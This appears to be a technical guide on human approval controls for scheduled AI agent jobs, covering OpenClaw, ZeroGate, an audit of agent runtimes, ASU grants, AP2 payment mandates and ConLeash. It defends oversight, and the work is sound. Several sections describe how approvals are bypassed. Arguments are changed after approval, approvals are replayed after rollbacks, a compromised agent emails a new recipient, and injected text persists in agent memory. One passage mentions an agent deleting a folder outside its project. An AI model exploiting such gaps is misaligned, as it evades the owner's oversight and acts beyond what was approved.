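| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused many of the requests. In some attempts the model could not have discovered the change, so the first column doesn't measure only carelessness. The second column is encouraging for the three strongest models, but a notice helps only if it arrives before the model acts.

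Sometimes the model has no chance to react to a change made while an operation awaits approval. LangChain, a framework for building agents, shows the model the current data when the model requests an operation, but runs the operation after approval without checking the data again. In tests where the owner changed something during the wait, LangChain ran all 28 affected operations. With Santos-Grueiro's check added, it ran none of them.

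A job can continue after a refusal if the agent has permission for a fallback. In a test with the coding agent OpenHands, the owner silently withdrew approval to publish to the live site, and the release service then refused to publish there. In 11 of 12 attempts, the three strongest models published to a test site instead. Their instructions named it as the fallback, and they had separate permission to use it. The owner of the Friday job could plan for a refusal by giving the agent separate permission to save the report as a draft.

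The extra check added less than a millisecond on average. Unnecessary refusals are a bigger drawback, because an approval tied to one version of a record stops working when anyone changes any part of it. When 16 processes tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its change invalidated the other 15 approvals.

### ZeroGate and approval before the release time

The exact operation a scheduled job will perform is sometimes known well before it runs. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026), a September report from the company Ond Holdings, describes a team that finishes a report before its release time. The file, destination and account are already fixed, so an approval service can review that exact upload and sign a pass for it. At the release time, a program called the gate checks the pass and permits the upload. Any change to the file or destination requires a new approval.

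This would suit the Friday job. The agent could finish the PDF on Thursday afternoon, and the owner could approve the exact email before going home. The software would then send it at six the next morning, when nobody is awake to answer a card. However, the report would lack Thursday evening's sales.

At the release time, a trusted program rebuilds the description of the operation from the data it is about to send, instead of using the one in the pass. The gate checks that the signature is valid, that the rebuilt description matches the pass, and that the pass has not expired. In a single database transaction, it then marks the nonce as used, updates any spending or usage limit, and stores a receipt. It releases the request only after these steps. While testing, Wang found that the gate read the clock before waiting for the database, so a pass could expire during the wait and still get through.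 The repaired gate reads the clock after the wait.

Wang measured the design on 4,800 writes to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, with an automatic policy in place of a human approver. All the writes succeeded, and the stored files matched the approved ones. With one worker, preparing the approval in advance cut the time within which 95% of writes finished the final step from 25 to 11 milliseconds. But the average time for the whole process, including preparation and waiting, rose from 53 milliseconds to over four seconds. These differences matter little for a weekly email, where the benefit of preparing the approval in advance is that the owner can decide during working hours.

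The fault tests are more useful here, although Wang ran each of the ten cases only once. The gate admitted only one of eight processes that presented the same pass at the same time, and three of eight that had separate passes but shared a limit of three. It also refused altered content and an expired pass. Wang then stopped the program after it had used up a pass but before the upload. The gate refused a second use of the pass, and Wang recovered by resending the saved request. Resending was safe because the storage service won't create the same file twice, and the program could compare the stored contents with the approved ones. Wang does not claim that resending would be safe for email or payments.

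The Friday email would need a pass that lasts more than twelve hours, but Wang tested passes that were valid for only five minutes. Wang warns against extending that period without a security justification, because the gate checks the facts behind an approval only against its own stored copy. If the owner withdraws permission on Thursday night and nobody updates that copy, the email still goes out. Two gates with separate databases could each accept a copy of the same pass. The tests also relied on a trusted program to hold the credential for the service that carried out the uploads. An agent with that credential could have bypassed the gate.

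### OpenClaw's checks before launch

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories in which an agent product did something its approval did not cover. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, two Cursor and two Claude Code, and all the flaws have since been fixed. In 12 of the 17, nothing had changed between approval and execution, but the product ran something outside the approval, such as the approved program with different arguments. In the other five, the product still accepted the approval after a change that should have invalidated it.

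| Product | What changed after approval | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The command that starts an approved tool server | A changed command needs a new approval |
| OpenClaw | The contents of an approved script | Compare the script with a snapshot from the time of approval |
| OpenClaw | The program that a command name leads to | Check that the name still leads to the approved program |
| OpenClaw | The folder that a link leads to | Refuse a working folder that is a link |
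| OpenClaw | The owner's policy, while an approved action was in a queue | Check the policy again when delivering the action |

In most of these cases the approval had never covered what ran, which suggests that checking again before launch is only part of the solution. The numbers don't measure how often such failures happen, and they can't be used to rank products by safety, since a project that publishes more advisories may just be more open about its faults.

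When a command such as `python3 report.py --week 49` needs approval, OpenClaw now records the working folder, the exact arguments, the environment settings and the program that `python3` resolves to. If other software could overwrite that program, OpenClaw also stores a digest of its contents. It then tries to identify the one local script that the command will run, here `report.py`, and takes a snapshot of it. Just before launch, OpenClaw checks again and refuses to run the command if a colleague has edited the script or `python3` now resolves to a different program.

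OpenClaw refuses to run a command based on an approval if it can't identify exactly one script file. An advisory in the OSV vulnerability database explains why. Before version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw recognised only a fixed list of script-running programs. For others, it took no snapshot and skipped the final check, so a script rewritten after approval could still run. The fix added more programs to the list and made OpenClaw refuse the rest by default.

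When the approved command runs on another of the owner's machines, OpenClaw sends the version it stored when it asked for approval. It ignores later edits to the command or folder and rejects the request if the environment settings have changed. It also rejects a second use of an "Allow Once" approval and checks the current policy just before launch.

OpenClaw describes the file check as "best-effort", and for the Friday command it covers `report.py` but not the libraries that the script loads. OpenClaw also explains that when a command on a remote machine starts other programs through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, the machine begins checking the identity of those programs only when the approved command arrives. It would therefore miss a replacement made while the owner was deciding. All these checks apply only when approval is required, and scheduled commands on the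 main host don't require it by default.

Every design has some point after which withdrawing an approval cannot stop the operation. In OpenClaw, each recorded use of a standing grant permits one start, so the command may run even if the owner revokes the grant just after the use is recorded. OpenClaw still checks that the run is active and that the machine's policy allows the command. But if the owner tries to tighten that policy while a scheduled command is starting, OpenClaw may reject the change, and the owner has to try again. The owner should at least be able to find out whether a withdrawal came in time.

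### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Most firms will use the approval feature of an agent runtime, the software that runs an agent and carries out its tool calls, rather than build their own enforcement point. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues published an audit of ten runtimes. They tested nine, each in its own isolated environment, with a simple stand-in for the language model so that the results would not depend on a model's choices. They assessed the tenth, OpenClaw, only by reading its code. The results fill twelve rows because two of the runtimes have two approval features each.

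The audit leaves out Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. The team wrote manual tests for these proprietary products but did not run them. The audit's counts also exclude results based on reading code or documentation, including all results for OpenClaw. One runtime, smolagents, has no approval feature.

The team tested binding by asking who could change the operation after approval. A runtime failed if a program that can resume the paused run could change the operation, got a partial result if only a program that can edit the saved run could, and passed if neither could. Deliberate edits to the arguments by the approver did not count as a failure.

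Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding in eight rows: three passed, one was partial and four failed.

| Runtime | Only the approved operation runs | An approval works only once |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | Runs again after a rollback |
| AutoGen, approval of code | Pass | Pass |
| MCP Python SDK | Pass | Not applicable |
| Google ADK | Partial | Runs again after a rollback |
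| LangGraph | Fail | Runs again after a rollback |
| Agno | Fail | Runs again after a rollback |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | Runs again after a rollback |
| CrewAI, check before each tool call | Fail, low severity | Pass |

LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes, even if they have changed since approval. The OpenAI runtime compares the arguments with those in the approved call and rejects a mismatch. An earlier public report listed Agno's problem only in versions up to 3.0.9, but it was also reproduced in 3.1.3, the latest version tested. Version 3.1.3 did fix a related fault, so repeating the same approved call no longer runs it twice.

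The right-hand column matters for scheduled jobs because an administrator may respond to a crash with a rollback, which restores a run to an earlier saved state. In five rows, the restored state still listed the approval as unused, and the operation ran a second time. This happened because these runtimes store the approval as part of the run, without its own nonce or expiry time. A firm can prevent this by recording used approvals in a separate database that a rollback of the run does not change. The runtimes in the two rows that passed avoid the problem by asking for approval again on every call.

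Kodathala and colleagues say the audit describes each runtime's documented approval feature, not everything a team could build with it. A team can close several of the gaps by giving each approval a nonce and letting only a trusted service resume runs. All the products are changing quickly, so some results may not hold for the next release.

The same team also compared bound and unbound approvals in scripted tests. The unbound version approved a whole run or session, while ASU's approval named the exact operation. In four of the tests, the attack came after approval and changed the arguments, reused the approval, applied a standing grant to a new recipient, or redirected a file link. These attacks always succeeded against the unbound approval and never against ASU, a result the team calls expected. The approvers were simulated, and each test used only one technique, so a more persistent attacker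 might do better.

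## When may one approval cover later runs of the same job?

The checks that make an approval safe for week 49's email also stop it from covering week 50's, so the owner gets another approval prompt. That is tolerable once a week, but an hourly job would need someone to answer prompts day and night, and the owner may switch them off.

A standing grant avoids this, but the owner has to decide how far a later operation may differ from the one on the card. The owner has four broad choices.

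| Choice | What runs without a new card | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Nothing | Any change that the approver notices | A card for each operation in each run, and delays when nobody is awake |
| Repeat one exact operation | The same operation, with every recorded detail unchanged | Any change to a recorded detail | A new card whenever a date, file name or message changes |
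| Allow bounded variation | Operations that differ only in named fields, within set limits | Changes to the fixed fields | Somebody must choose the limits, and everything inside them runs unseen |
| Allow a whole tool | Any use of that tool | Use of other tools | A harmful use of the tool runs unseen |

Even the second choice fixes only the request, not the result. For example, the same command, `delete-reports --older-than 90`, deletes different files every night.

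A grant that covers a whole tool can be the slowest to withdraw. In OpenClaw, a whole-tool grant for the Codex coding agent has no expiry field, and the software reads it only when preparing a session. After deleting the grant, the owner must start a new session or restart for the change to take effect, and may also have to remove a separate approval stored in Codex's own settings.

### OpenClaw's standing grants

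For commands in scheduled jobs, OpenClaw uses exact repetition. When the owner answers "Always allow" on a card from such a job, the software creates a standing grant that covers one combination of:

- the agent
- the job
- the job's configuration
- the text of the command
- the working folder
- the environment settings that the command requests

A later run can proceed without showing the card only if all six match. The command, folder and environment must match byte for byte, so one extra space makes the card appear again. A second job can't use the grant, even if it runs the same command in the same folder. The owner sees these terms explained on the card before answering, which is useful because "Always allow" means something broader elsewhere in the product.

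By default, a grant lasts until the owner revokes it. The owner can set an expiry in days for a single grant when approving it, or change the default for all future grants. OpenClaw's *Approvals*, the reference for its command-line tools, gives the example of a 30-day grant:

```bash
openclaw approvals resolve <id> allow-always --expires-in-days 30
```

The software fixes these terms when it creates the grant. If a firm decides in December that all grants should last 30 days, grants created in November keep their old terms, and someone has to revoke them by hand.

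OpenClaw lists standing grants in its control panel and on the command line, where whoever operates the installation can see them but the public cannot. For each grant, it shows the job, the exact command, how many times the grant has been used and its state, such as "expires in 12 days" or "revoked". The use count helps operators spot grants that no job needs any more, but OpenClaw describes no way to limit how many times a grant can be used.

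If a grant is revoked, the next run needs approval again. The grant also ends if the owner deletes the job, substantively edits it, or reverses the original approval. Pausing and resuming an unchanged job does not end the grant.

Some commands prompt on every run, whatever the owner answers:

- commands that use a file whose contents could change, such as an editable script
- commands that contain a heredoc, a block of text passed to a program as its input
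- commands with a program written directly into them, if the owner has turned on strict checking for these
- commands that suppress auditing.

OpenClaw can also be set to request approval for every command, even if the owner has saved an "always" answer. Standing grants for jobs work only on the main host so far. A scheduled command on another of the owner's machines produces no approval card, so the owner cannot choose "Always allow".

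Kodathala and colleagues read OpenClaw's code and rated its saved approvals as partly resistant to reuse on a different operation. The software compares parsed arguments rather than checking a digest that the approver signed. The comparison can still be exact, but its protection depends on the software and database that hold the grant.

### The Friday report under exact matching

Because `--week 50` does not match `--week 49`, OpenClaw requires the Friday owner's approval again each week. The grant for week 49 stays on the list and, unless it has an expiry date, remains valid for a command the job may never run again. After a year, the list could hold 52 such grants.

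OpenClaw would still require approval for every run if the command left out the week number and the script worked it out from the date. The command would then be the same every Friday, `python3 report.py`, but colleagues can edit `report.py`, so the first exception above applies.

The owner could instead turn the script into a standalone program, `weekly-report`, and install it where other software can't overwrite it. OpenClaw identifies a protected program by its location alone and still offers "Always allow" for it, so one grant should cover every Friday's run. However, an administrator can update the program without triggering a new approval card, so whoever controls that folder effectively approves any changes.

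Another option is a hand-written rule. Outside its standing grants, OpenClaw keeps an allowlist for each agent, and a rule on it can describe the permitted arguments with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. This one accepts the weeks from 1 to 53 and nothing else:

```json
{
  "pattern": "python3",
  "argPattern": "^/srv/reports/report\\.py --week ([1-9]|[1-4][0-9]|5[0-3])$"
}
```

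In the mode that asks only about unlisted commands, `python3 /srv/reports/report.py --week 50` would then run without a card. This is close to what the owner wanted, but the rule protects less than a standing grant. It belongs to the agent, not the Friday job, so the agent could use it in any other job or in a chat, and it has no expiry field. The pattern needs the script's full path because a hand-written rule doesn't fix the working folder, and a bare `report.py` could be any file of that name. Since no approval takes place, OpenClaw has no approved snapshot of the script to compare with the current one.

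A `python3` command that doesn't match the pattern above can still run if another allowlist entry permits `python3` with any arguments.

### How many cards each choice produces

Consider an hourly job with three operations that need approval: downloading new orders, updating a stock list and posting a short summary. If the owner must approve each operation every time, the job produces 24 × 3 = 72 approval cards a day. If all three repeat exactly, the owner answers three cards during setup and none after that. If the summary includes the time, it differs in every run, and the job still produces 24 cards a day.

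A job that runs *r* times a day and has *g* operations that need approval produces *r* × *g* approval cards a day if the software requests approval every time. With exact grants, it produces *r* × *v* cards a day, where *v* is the number of those operations that change from run to run.

| Choice | Hourly job, nothing varies | Hourly job, one operation varies | Friday job, command and email both vary |
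|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 72 a day | 72 a day | 2 a week |
| Exact repetition | 0 after setup | 24 a day | 2 a week |
| Bounded variation, if the changes stay within the limits | 0 after setup | 0 after setup | 0 after setup |
| Whole tool | 0 after setup | 0 after setup | 0 after setup |

Exact grants don't reduce the number of approvals for the owner of the Friday job, because both operations change every week. For the hourly job, it helps to find out why an operation varies before widening the grant. The summary includes the time, and removing it would cut the approval cards from 24 a day to none without letting the agent do anything more.

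An owner who sleeps from eleven to seven would also miss eight of the 24 cards. Those eight requests would lapse under OpenClaw's default 30-minute deadline, and a third of the day's summaries would never appear.

Expiry dates, on the other hand, add little work for the owner. If the three exact grants last 30 days each, the owner answers three approval cards every 30 days, compared with 2,160 if every action needed approval. Few owners would notice the extra work compared with a permanent grant, and a forgotten job would lose its permissions within a month.

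The number of cards is a poor guide to how wide a grant should be. The bottom two rows of the table are identical, although one might allow a summary of up to 200 characters in one channel and the other might allow any message to anyone.

### Bounded grants in ASU

In ASU, Kodathala and colleagues put an "allow similar" box on the approval card, which lets the owner approve later operations that vary within limits. If the owner ticks it, ASU builds a grant from the approved operation, and the agent does not help write its terms.

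Recipients, accounts, file paths, web addresses and all other arguments in the grant must keep their approved values, except that an amount of money may vary up to a cap and free text may vary up to a maximum length. The grant also has a maximum number of uses, a cap on the total amount and an expiry time.

For the Friday email, this means the accountant's address stays fixed while the subject and body can mention week 50. Because `week-50.pdf` is a different path from `week-49.pdf`, the job would have to save each report under the same name, such as `latest.pdf`. The grant would also have to leave out any digest of the file's contents, like the one in the descriptor for the one-time approval, because the figures change every week. The owner would therefore be approving whatever PDF is at that path on Friday morning.

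Free text is also a risk, because even a short email to the right person can do damage, for example by telling the accountant that the firm has a new bank account. A length limit doesn't prevent that. Kodathala and colleagues proved that an operation under a grant uses the approved tool and recipient, that its amount is no higher than the approved one, and that the number of uses stays within its limit, but their formal proofs did not include free text. If the weekly message never needs to change, the job could use a fixed sentence.

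ASU is awkward for scheduled jobs because each grant covers a single tool in a single session. If every Friday run starts a new session, last week's grant no longer applies and the owner has to answer a new approval card each week. A version for recurring jobs would need to tie the grant to the job, as OpenClaw does, and specify when the grant ends.

ASU also limits total activity across grants. Under its standard policy, a user's agents can carry out up to five operations that do more than read, and spend up to $200, within ten minutes. Exceeding either limit requires a fresh approval, even if a grant covers the action. This stops an agent from splitting one large payment into many small ones, but it can also interrupt ordinary jobs. For example, two hourly jobs that both start on the hour and carry out three such operations each would exceed the limit of five.

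#### Results with attentive and careless approvers

Kodathala and colleagues tested what happens when a compromised agent has permission to send status emails and tries to reach a new recipient. Their simulated attentive approver reads the main fields of the card but overlooks some differences, and their simulated careless approver approves without reading 30% of the time. The table shows how often the email reached the wrong recipient.

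| Simulated approver | No grant on offer | Grant on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Careless | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Without a grant, the email to the new recipient appears as an ordinary card. The team assumed that the attentive approver misses the changed address 20% of the time. With a grant, the software compares the address and always detects a difference.

The careless approver does worse with a grant because, as the team explains, carelessly approving a grant also approves its later uses. The recipient in an ASU grant can't change, so the likely danger is a grant that names the wrong one from the start. Without the grant, the approver would have to make a new mistake for each misdirected email.

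These numbers come from 20 trials for each combination and rely on assumed error rates for the approvers, so they are weak evidence of how often real people would make either mistake. The direction of the result seems believable, though. A grant replaces many small decisions with a single larger one, and it helps only if the owner takes more care over that decision. A low limit on uses reduces the damage when the owner isn't careful enough. For the Friday email, a limit of 12 would require a new card about once a quarter and allow at most 12 further emails to a wrong address.

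The experiments do not show how many cards grants save. The team also simulated approvers who get tired, using tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents. Grants made no difference there because none of those tasks repeats a similar operation. A recurring job consists almost entirely of similar operations, so it would be a much better test.

### Spending mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

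The bounded grant is more developed in payments. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol for purchases by AI agents. AP2 is still being developed as a standard at the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys.

AP2 calls a signed permission a mandate. A user who is present sees the finished purchase and approves it directly. A user who will be absent approves an "open" mandate, which sets limits instead of specifying a purchase. The agent later fills in the details, signs the resulting "closed" mandate with its own key and sends both. The companies that handle the payment check the closed mandate against the limits in the open one. The open mandate names the agent's key, so another agent that steals the mandate can't use it.

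AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limits that a user can set on a payment. They include:

- a list of permitted payees
- a list of permitted cards or accounts
- a minimum and maximum amount
- how often the agent may pay, from daily to annually or on demand, and how many times
- the earliest and latest dates for a payment
- a total budget.

Suppose the firm lets its agent pay the accountant's fee. The mandate allows up to 12 monthly payments of €150 to €250 each, with a total budget of €2,400. Without the budget, the agent could spend up to 12 × €250 = €3,000, so the budget lowers the maximum by €600.

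It is also harder to enforce. A checker can compare the payee and the amount with the mandate by looking at one payment. For the budget, it must know what the agent has already spent. If *B* is the budget and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the payments, payment number *n* passes only if

`a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ B`

If the fee is €240 every month, ten payments use up the budget exactly and the checker should refuse the eleventh. Without a running tally, it would allow all 12, because each goes to the right payee, is within the amount range, and is one of the 12 permitted payments. The total would be €2,880.

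Limits on the number of payments and the interval between them also require a record of past payments. AP2 requires this tracking, but the signed mandate can't provide it because it isn't updated after each payment. Kodathala and colleagues tested AP2's reference code and found that it enforces a total budget only if the company using it stores earlier payments and supplies their sum. When they left this out, two payments that were each below the budget both passed. The other checks worked well, and the researchers could not use a mandate for a different payee or currency.

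The tally must also stay correct when payments happen simultaneously, so checking it and adding to it must be one indivisible step, like checking an approval and marking it as used. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) notes that agents are meant to use mandates outside any continuing user session, so the owner probably won't be watching when a total goes wrong.

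The agent should not be the one keeping the running total. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* tells designers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker. Yet its rule against spending the same mandate twice applies mainly to the agent, which must not sign an overlapping payment until it has a receipt showing that the earlier one failed. The payment companies may reject overlapping payments but do not have to. A firm that relies on a budget should find out which company keeps the total.

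The units for spending limits are also unclear in AP2. AP2 expresses payments in cents, so 27999 means $279.99. It also defines the amount range in cents, but its example gives a maximum of `100.50`, which looks like dollars. It doesn't specify a unit for the budget, and the example is `1000.00`. If the firm writes its €2,400 budget as 240000 cents and the checker treats that number as euros, the agent can spend up to €240,000.

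AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandate lasts one hour. An hour suits an agent buying concert tickets, but a mandate for 12 monthly payments has to last about a year. During that year, the firm depends on limits other than the expiry time. Even under a standing permission, a merchant that doubts whether an order fits the mandate can send the purchase back to the user for approval.

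In the EU, a mandate with an amount range wouldn't qualify for the current exemption for recurring payments.

### ConLeash and reusable consent rules

ASU sets in advance which kinds of field may vary. ConLeash, the system Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) describe in *Options, Not Clicks*, lets the user choose instead. It sits between an agent and its tools and works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two.

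ConLeash describes each tool call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does (read, write, delete, run a program or start a process). It compares the call with the rules that the user has already approved. In symbols, a call φ fits a rule φ′ if

`φ ⊑ φ′  ⇔  source ⊑ source′, destination ⊑ destination′, sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′ and effects ⊑ effects′`

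where ⊑ means "is no broader than". One file is narrower than its folder, and the folder is narrower than the whole disk. A rule that allows reading doesn't allow deleting, even if the same tool does both. All four parts must fit, so a wide permission in one can't make up for a missing permission in another.

If a call fits what the user has already allowed, ConLeash lets it run without asking. Otherwise, it asks the user and offers several scopes for the answer. For a request to read `/project/src/lib/utils.py`, the choices could be that file, everything in its folder, or everything under `/project/src`. The answer becomes a rule for later calls. When the closest matching rules disagree, ConLeash asks the user again.

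Their example is an agent that emails a financial report, and the card lets the user limit the files and the recipients. The owner of the Friday job could allow attachments from `/srv/reports` to the accountant's address. Week 50's PDF would then go out under its new name without a new card, which an ASU grant would not allow. But any other file in that folder could also go to the accountant, so the firm shouldn't keep payroll files there.

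Users can also write prohibitions in plain language, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients", and these override every permission. To enforce them, ConLeash tracks sensitive data from step to step, so that compressing a file doesn't remove its label. It can't predict what a script will do, so it marks everything that a script produces as sensitive. If the owner of the Friday job had forbidden the agent to send sensitive data outside the firm, ConLeash would block the report every week, even if the owner answered "allow".

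#### What the evaluation found

Li and colleagues built a test set of 984 sequences of tool calls, based on 13 real tool servers. A language model wrote the sequences and the researchers reviewed them. ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2% of steps. It let through 98.3% of harmless calls and caught 99.4% of the calls that should have led to a card or a refusal.

ConLeash caught every call that went beyond an approved boundary. Its mistakes there were to show unnecessary approval cards, often because the language model that classifies the calls had described two similar ones differently. It enforced prohibitions less reliably, fully handling 86.4% of the sequences that broke one when they involved a single server and 73.9% when they involved several. It had trouble with rules such as "never add external attendees to calendar events" because it has no way to express which email domains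 belong to the firm.

The team also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers at two companies. Among 1,435 tool calls, they found 291 that went beyond what the user had approved earlier.

| Type of permission | Crossings caught, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| "Always allow" for a tool or a server | 0 |
| Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model judges each call | 6 |
| ConLeash | 278 |

The first row is the most useful for this question. A whole-tool grant caught nothing because it applies whatever the arguments are. In one session, an agent that had been working in one project deleted a folder in another. The comparison with auto mode is less fair, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because that mode checks for operations that are dangerous in themselves and doesn't track what the user approved earlier. The researchers also used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary to decide what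 counted as a crossing, which favours their system.

In a study, 16 people chose a limited "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and one covering the whole tool in 13.3% of their decisions with ordinary prompts. ConLeash then approved 41.9% of the tool calls without asking. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

So people seem willing to grant standing permission when they can limit it, but this helps only if they choose sensible limits. Thirteen of the 16 had said beforehand that they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and someone with that habit could also pick the widest option on a ConLeash card. ASU's careless approver shows how that can go wrong.

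ConLeash isn't ready for scheduled jobs either. It takes a set of rules at the start of a session and returns an updated set at the end, so in principle a job could carry its rules from one run to the next, but the tests covered only single sessions. Classifying a call took 4.69 seconds on average, and the decision itself took about 8 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a job that runs at six on a Friday morning. The more serious problem is that ConLeash can't express time limits such as "allow for today". If the firm changes accountants in March, the permission to send reports to the old one stays in force until somebody removes it.

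## Which changes to a job should cancel its approval?

Most scheduled jobs change within a few months of being approved. Colleagues reword the instructions, move the start time, switch to a newer model and fix bugs in the script, usually without thinking about the approval. Ending the standing grant after every edit would send the owner a new approval card even for a corrected spelling mistake, but if the grant survived all edits, it could end up covering a job the owner has never seen.

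Suppose the Friday job has a standing grant to run `report.py` and email the PDF to the accountant. The grant fixes the script, recipient and sending account, but lets the week number and covering message vary. Nine things about the job might later change.

| Change | Should the grant survive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Someone corrects a typo in the job's title | Yes | The title has no effect on what the job does |
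| The job gets a new start time | Usually | The same email goes out at a different hour |
| The job gets new instructions | No | The instructions decide what the agent tries to do |
| Someone adds a recipient | No | Another person would receive the firm's figures |
| A colleague edits `report.py` | No | The same command now runs a different program |
| A new model runs the job | Yes for the command, no for the email | The model writes the covering message |
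| The email tool changes | No, unless someone has checked that it still does the same thing | The same tool call may have a different effect |
| The job gets new credentials | Yes for a new password, no for a different account or wider access | A new password doesn't change what the agent can do |
| Someone weakens the sandbox | No | The owner accepted the risk with the old sandbox in place |

Correcting a job's title is harmless only if the title is just a label. If the software passes the title to the model with the instructions, or uses it as the email's subject line, the correction changes the model's input or the email the accountant receives. Whether an edit cancels approval should depend on where the software uses the field, not on what the field is called.

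Moving the run from six to seven on Fridays delays the email by an hour. Changing it from weekly to hourly would send 8,760 emails a year instead of 52, which the owner didn't agree to. If the grant states how often the job may run, the software can distinguish these two edits.

Changing a job's instructions should end its grant, even if the grant covers only one exact command. Suppose a clean-up job is instructed to copy old reports to an archive and then run `delete-reports --older-than 90`. If a colleague removes the sentence about the archive, the approved command stays the same, but it now deletes the only copies. The drawback is that rewording the instructions for clarity also ends the grant, because a program that compares text can't distinguish a clearer sentence from a new instruction.

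A new model is the hardest case because it changes none of the fields in the grant, only the choices that the grant leaves open. For the Friday command, the model can choose little more than whether and when to run it. But the model also writes the weekly email to an outside firm, and the owner has seen only the old model's messages. The owner should therefore approve the email again, and also the command in a job like the clean-up, where the order of the steps matters. The firm running the job may not notice the switch, since a job can take its model from a general setting that someone changes for other reasons.

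Many firms change passwords on a schedule, so a grant tied to the password itself would keep ending for no good reason. A grant that ignores the sandbox could last too long, because someone can weaken the sandbox without changing the job. If the owner approved `report.py` knowing that it couldn't reach the internet, a fault in the script can do far more damage once someone opens the network.

### What ends a grant in OpenClaw

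In OpenClaw, deleting a job or substantively editing it ends its standing grants, but pausing it does not. Restoring the job's earlier definition doesn't revive the grants, so the next run still needs a new approval.

The documentation doesn't list which edits count as substantive. OpenClaw's command-line reference omits the word and warns that editing a job ends its grants. An owner therefore can't tell in advance whether correcting the title will lead to a new card, so it is safest to assume that any saved edit will.

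A single edit can change a lot. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* gives an example that replaces the instructions and the model together:

```bash
openclaw automations edit <jobId> --message "Updated prompt" --model "opus"
```

An administrator, or an owner named in the configuration, can also ask the agent in a chat to edit a job. For each edit, OpenClaw gives the agent a single-use permission that expires after 60 seconds. If the agent misunderstands the request and rewrites the Friday instructions, the old standing grant shouldn't cover the new version.

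A firm that builds its own approval rules can't simply copy a scheduler's rules for which edits matter, because scheduling and approval are different decisions. After a restart, OpenClaw may delay an overdue job. Changing the job's label or content leaves that delay in place, but changing its schedule makes the scheduler decide again. For approvals, new instructions usually matter more than a new start time.

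Keeping the grant makes sense when someone pauses a job for a week's holiday. It is riskier when they pause the job in spring and resume it in December, because the accountant may have changed by then. An expiry date on the grant would require a new approval after a pause that long.

An update to the approval software can also cancel approvals. Before version 2026.8.1, OpenClaw didn't tie an "Always allow" answer in an ordinary session to a folder. The new version does, and because the old records didn't include the folder, the upgrade deactivated them. Owners had to run the affected work again and approve it in the right folder. Hand-written rules stayed in force.

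### Why restored text should not revive a grant

Suppose the owner approves revision 12 of the Friday job. On Tuesday a colleague replaces the accountant's address with her own to test the email, and on Thursday she changes it back.

| Revision | Recipient | Same digest as the approved job? | Same revision number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The accountant | Yes | Yes |
| 13 | The colleague | No | No |
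| 14 | The accountant | Yes | No |

Software that compares only digests would accept the old grant on Friday. Programmers call this the ABA problem. A value changes from A to B and back to A, so checking only the current value misses both changes.

This restored job is probably safe, as many are, but the digest covers only the job definition. A run under revision 13 may have saved files or notes that later runs will use. The owner may also have edited a job precisely to end its grant. If a colleague then restores the old text from a backup, the permission comes back without anyone deciding that it should.

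A revision number prevents this because it only goes up. The grant is for revision 12 and the restored job is revision 14, so they don't match. OpenClaw doesn't document how it handles a restored job internally. It could compare revision numbers or permanently cancel the grant when the job is edited. Either way, the software must keep a record of the edit, because the restored text contains no trace of it.

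The digest is still useful because a revision number goes up only when someone saves the job in the normal way, so the number would miss a change made directly in the database. GitHub's agent workflows also check a digest when they start. If the digest is out of date, the software opens an issue explaining how to fix the problem, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026). That check detects outdated files, not missing approvals, but an approval system could use the same method.

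The main drawback of a revision number is that an owner who saves a mistake and undoes it ten seconds later has to approve the job again. A warning before saving would prevent many of these cases.

Under OpenClaw's guidance, undoing an upgrade should likewise not include restoring an older copy of the approval policy, which would "rewind permissions."

### When the script changes but the command does not

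If a colleague edits `report.py`, neither the revision number nor the digest of the job definition changes, because the definition contains only the command. OpenClaw therefore asks for approval on every run of such a command. A firm that still wants a standing grant can include the script's digest in it, so that any edit to the script cancels the grant. If colleagues edit the script twice a month, the owner answers about 24 cards a year instead of 52.

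The script may also read other files. Suppose it takes the addresses from `recipients.csv`, the wording from a template and the figures from the sales database. The grant has to leave out the database, as the descriptor did. But adding a line to `recipients.csv` has the same effect as adding a recipient to the job, so the grant should include a digest of that file. Whether it should also include a digest of the template is less clear. A firm that already lets the model write the covering message gains little by fixing the template.

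An agent makes it harder to separate files that supply information from files that control the job. The script handles a customer's comment in the sales database as ordinary data, but a model may treat a sentence in the comment as an instruction. If the model saves that sentence in its memory, the sentence can affect every later Friday run, although nobody has edited the job, the script or the list of recipients.

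### Six classes of change

In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, a July paper, Zhang and Zhang (2026) cover changes like this in a general model of when a grant should survive. They wrote it for agents that change as they work, by saving memories, learning skills or adding tools, so they treat the user as authorising the whole system, including the model, its instructions, memory, tools and any helper agents. They sort the changes that may make a grant out of date into six classes.

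| Class | Example in the Friday job | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, new instructions or a new entry in the agent's memory | Assess the agent again, and continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
| Capability | A new tool, wider file access, a new credential or changed tool code | Work out the possible effects again, then narrow the permission or request a new grant |
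| Delegation | The agent hands the email to a second agent | Give the second agent only the permission its part of the task needs |
| Task or phase | The agent finishes drafting the email and moves on to sending it | Use a separate permission for each phase |
| Trust context | Text from an incoming email becomes a lasting rule for the agent | Record where the text came from, and review it before any serious action |
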